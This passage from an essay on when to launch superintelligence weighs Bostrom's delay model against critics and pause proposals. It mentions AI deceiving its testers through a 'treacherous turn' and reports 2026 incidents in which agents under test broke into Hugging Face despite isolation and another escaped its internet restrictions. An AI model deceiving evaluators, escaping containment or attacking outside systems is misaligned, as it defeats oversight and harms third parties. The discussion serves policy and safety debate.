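Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 essay on astronomical waste, where he argued that a small gain in safety could justify a delay of millions of years. Most of the difference comes from whose survival he was considering. Someone alive now risks dying before the launch, with a chance of about 2.5 per cent a year, whereas humanity as a whole can outlive its individual members, so the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first.

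*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) calculates when launching superintelligence would give humanity the best chance of survival. Humanity faces a background danger every year, and the launch adds a one-time danger that falls over time. If the background danger is *h* a year and the launch danger falls at a rate of *k* a year, the best time to launch is when the launch danger has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *k*). The table shows this result for the central example alongside Bostrom's.

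| Whose survival counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% chance of dying | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Humanity, in a dangerous world | 0.5% chance of extinction | 23 years | 4.5% |
| Humanity, in a safer world | 0.1% chance of extinction | 38 years | 0.9% |

Even on the impersonal view, humanity should not wait millions of years if safety research keeps working, because little danger would remain after a few decades. But it should wait much longer, and accept much less danger, than on the person-affecting view. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

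A more worrying result of the same model is that developers who care mostly about their own survival should accept a larger risk than is good for humanity, so sharing safety techniques with them may sometimes do harm. Suppose a company would launch at a 15 per cent risk of extinction but not at 30 per cent. If a new technique cut the risk from 30 to 15 per cent, the company would launch, exposing everyone to a risk they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

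In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", but also wrote that a person-affecting view favours speed. His 2026 paper therefore does not simply reverse his earlier position. It makes a detailed case from the person-affecting side only. He had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal side too, but left that out because the paper was already so long.

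### Who agreed to the operation?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He had admired Bostrom as a leading thinker on existential risk. He regards Bostrom's restriction to people alive today as a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom answer a charge of recklessness by saying he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a disaster might prevent them from publishing the rest.

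He also objects that the model counts years of well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations, for example, which the model leaves out. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the suggestion absurd.

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports this objection, since a surgeon who believes an operation offers the best odds still has to ask the patient.

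Bostrom answered similar criticisms from others in the online discussion. He said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it might be part of a more plausible view and so was worth studying separately. On consent, he replied that a patient can benefit from an analysis of the odds no matter who makes the final decision. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it useful to know which way to push it.

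He is right that calculating the odds is different from deciding who may take the gamble. But in saying so he concedes Häggström's main point, because a favourable calculation gives nobody permission to launch. Dying people who want to take the risk could complain that they never consented to the delay. Their complaint has some merit, but most people think exposing others to a deadly risk needs a stronger justification than leaving them as they are.

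The two sides also disagree about what people want. Bostrom argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live, citing the debts they leave for later generations. Critics replied that governments also plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from indifference to extinction.

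Ordinary opinion gives some support to both the person-affecting model and the impersonal one, but doesn't clearly match either. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people did not at first consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity. More did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences or described a very good future.

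### Pausing with the machine already built

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first superintelligent system exists, because researchers could then study the real machine and use its abilities to help them. In his model, the danger falls very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system soon and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

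In one version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it repeatedly as they improve it. The chance of failing each test equals the system's actual danger at the time. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. Adjusting the launch date this way is better than fixing it in advance, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

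However, the model assumes that an AI does not try to deceive its testers. Even a very dangerous AI could pass the tests if it were planning a treacherous turn, the delayed betrayal that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*, and the researchers would wrongly become more confident that it was safe. The plan also assumes that people can safely keep a superintelligence in a laboratory while they study it, which Vinge doubted in 1993.

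An attack in July 2026 supports some of that doubt. A METR report from August describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. The agents were not superintelligent and did limited damage, but the attack happened during testing, the stage at which a pause is supposed to make people safer.

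Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong:

- If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.
- Work may move to military projects, secret programmes or less careful countries.
- Computers and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A state strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become a tyranny.
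- A temporary pause might become permanent, and nobody would ever get the benefits.

He doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. Several depend on how governments design the pause. An agreement that covered chips and algorithms as well as finished systems would leave less room for a sudden leap, but it would need stricter enforcement, which would increase the danger of tyranny.

He thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It is also short, since he estimates the current lead at a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer but would bring more of the problems he lists.

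### The proactionary case

Some transhumanists think such caution betrays the movement. In 2004 Max More proposed the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids a new technology until someone shows that it is safe. He argued that freedom to innovate is valuable, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count the benefits people would lose as well as the harms they would avoid. He also argued that protective measures should be proportionate to the size and likelihood of the harm.

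In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill part of humanity than all of it, and that the survivors could use the disruption to make changes that ordinary politics would block. He admires Herman Kahn, an American strategist who in the 1950s and 1960s planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller thinks this kind of preparation produced useful innovations even though the war never came.

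Fuller's main example is the internet, which he traces to the US Defense Department's wish to keep scientists in contact after an attack. But the engineers who built its forerunner, the ARPANET, said they mainly wanted to share scarce computers. A larger problem is that only survivors can learn from a disaster. The Cold War looks like a success to people who lived through it, but nobody would be left to draw lessons from a war or a machine that killed everyone. Fuller partly concedes this in his IEET essay, where he writes that those who do not survive a great change might judge it differently.

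More's principle is easier to defend, and it does not automatically favour speed. Bostrom's 2026 model follows the principle's main advice by counting the deaths that delay would cause, and in many cases waiting for years is still the best option under the model. A measure proportionate to the possible death of everyone could be very strict.

### Bans and voluntary pauses

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute that began as the Singularity Institute, take the opposite position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no use for people and would defeat any attempt to stop it. They add that engineers usually learn from their failures, but no one would survive the first serious failure with superintelligence.

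In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide treaty against further work on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states should be ready to destroy data centres that break the rules. As Bostrom notes, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to manage it safely, which would put human enhancement before superintelligence.

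Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. If the danger starts at 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about 36 years, or 97 years with a 3 per cent discount rate. If the danger never falls, the best choice under the formula is never to launch. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's moral assumptions and still support a long ban after reading Yudkowsky and Soares. The strongest part of their argument is that people could not recover from a failure. The weakest is that failure is almost certain, because nobody has observed how a superintelligence behaves.

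The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many public figures from the left and the right. The demand for public support would meet Häggström's objection about consent. The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its poll deserves some caution, but the result is much closer to Häggström's guess about public opinion than to Bostrom's model.

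The demand for scientific agreement conflicts directly with Bostrom's plan. He expects researchers to learn most about safety after they have built the machine, while the statement would ban them from building it until they had learned enough. The ban would do little except delay the machine if experiments on weaker systems can provide the evidence, but it might become permanent if only the real machine can.

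In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did. They became more willing to slow down in 2026, after their own systems had caused trouble. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August, and says its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

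In September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The proposals were a change of emphasis for Amodei, whom Häggström had earlier criticised for an essay that treated pushing ahead as the only option. The evaluators were the only step a company could take alone. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to them without waiting for others, and that Sam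 Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The company pauses resemble the kind Bostrom prefers, in which a leading developer gives up some of its lead. They also show how much competition limits such pauses. According to Semafor, Anthropic had already weakened its policy in February 2026, so that it would no longer promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its rivals.

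A pause of a few weeks can be worthwhile only if it allows very productive safety work. If research reduces a 50 per cent risk by 10 per cent a year, two weeks of it lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. At 90 per cent a year, which Bostrom classes as very fast in his model, two weeks would lower it by about 4 points.
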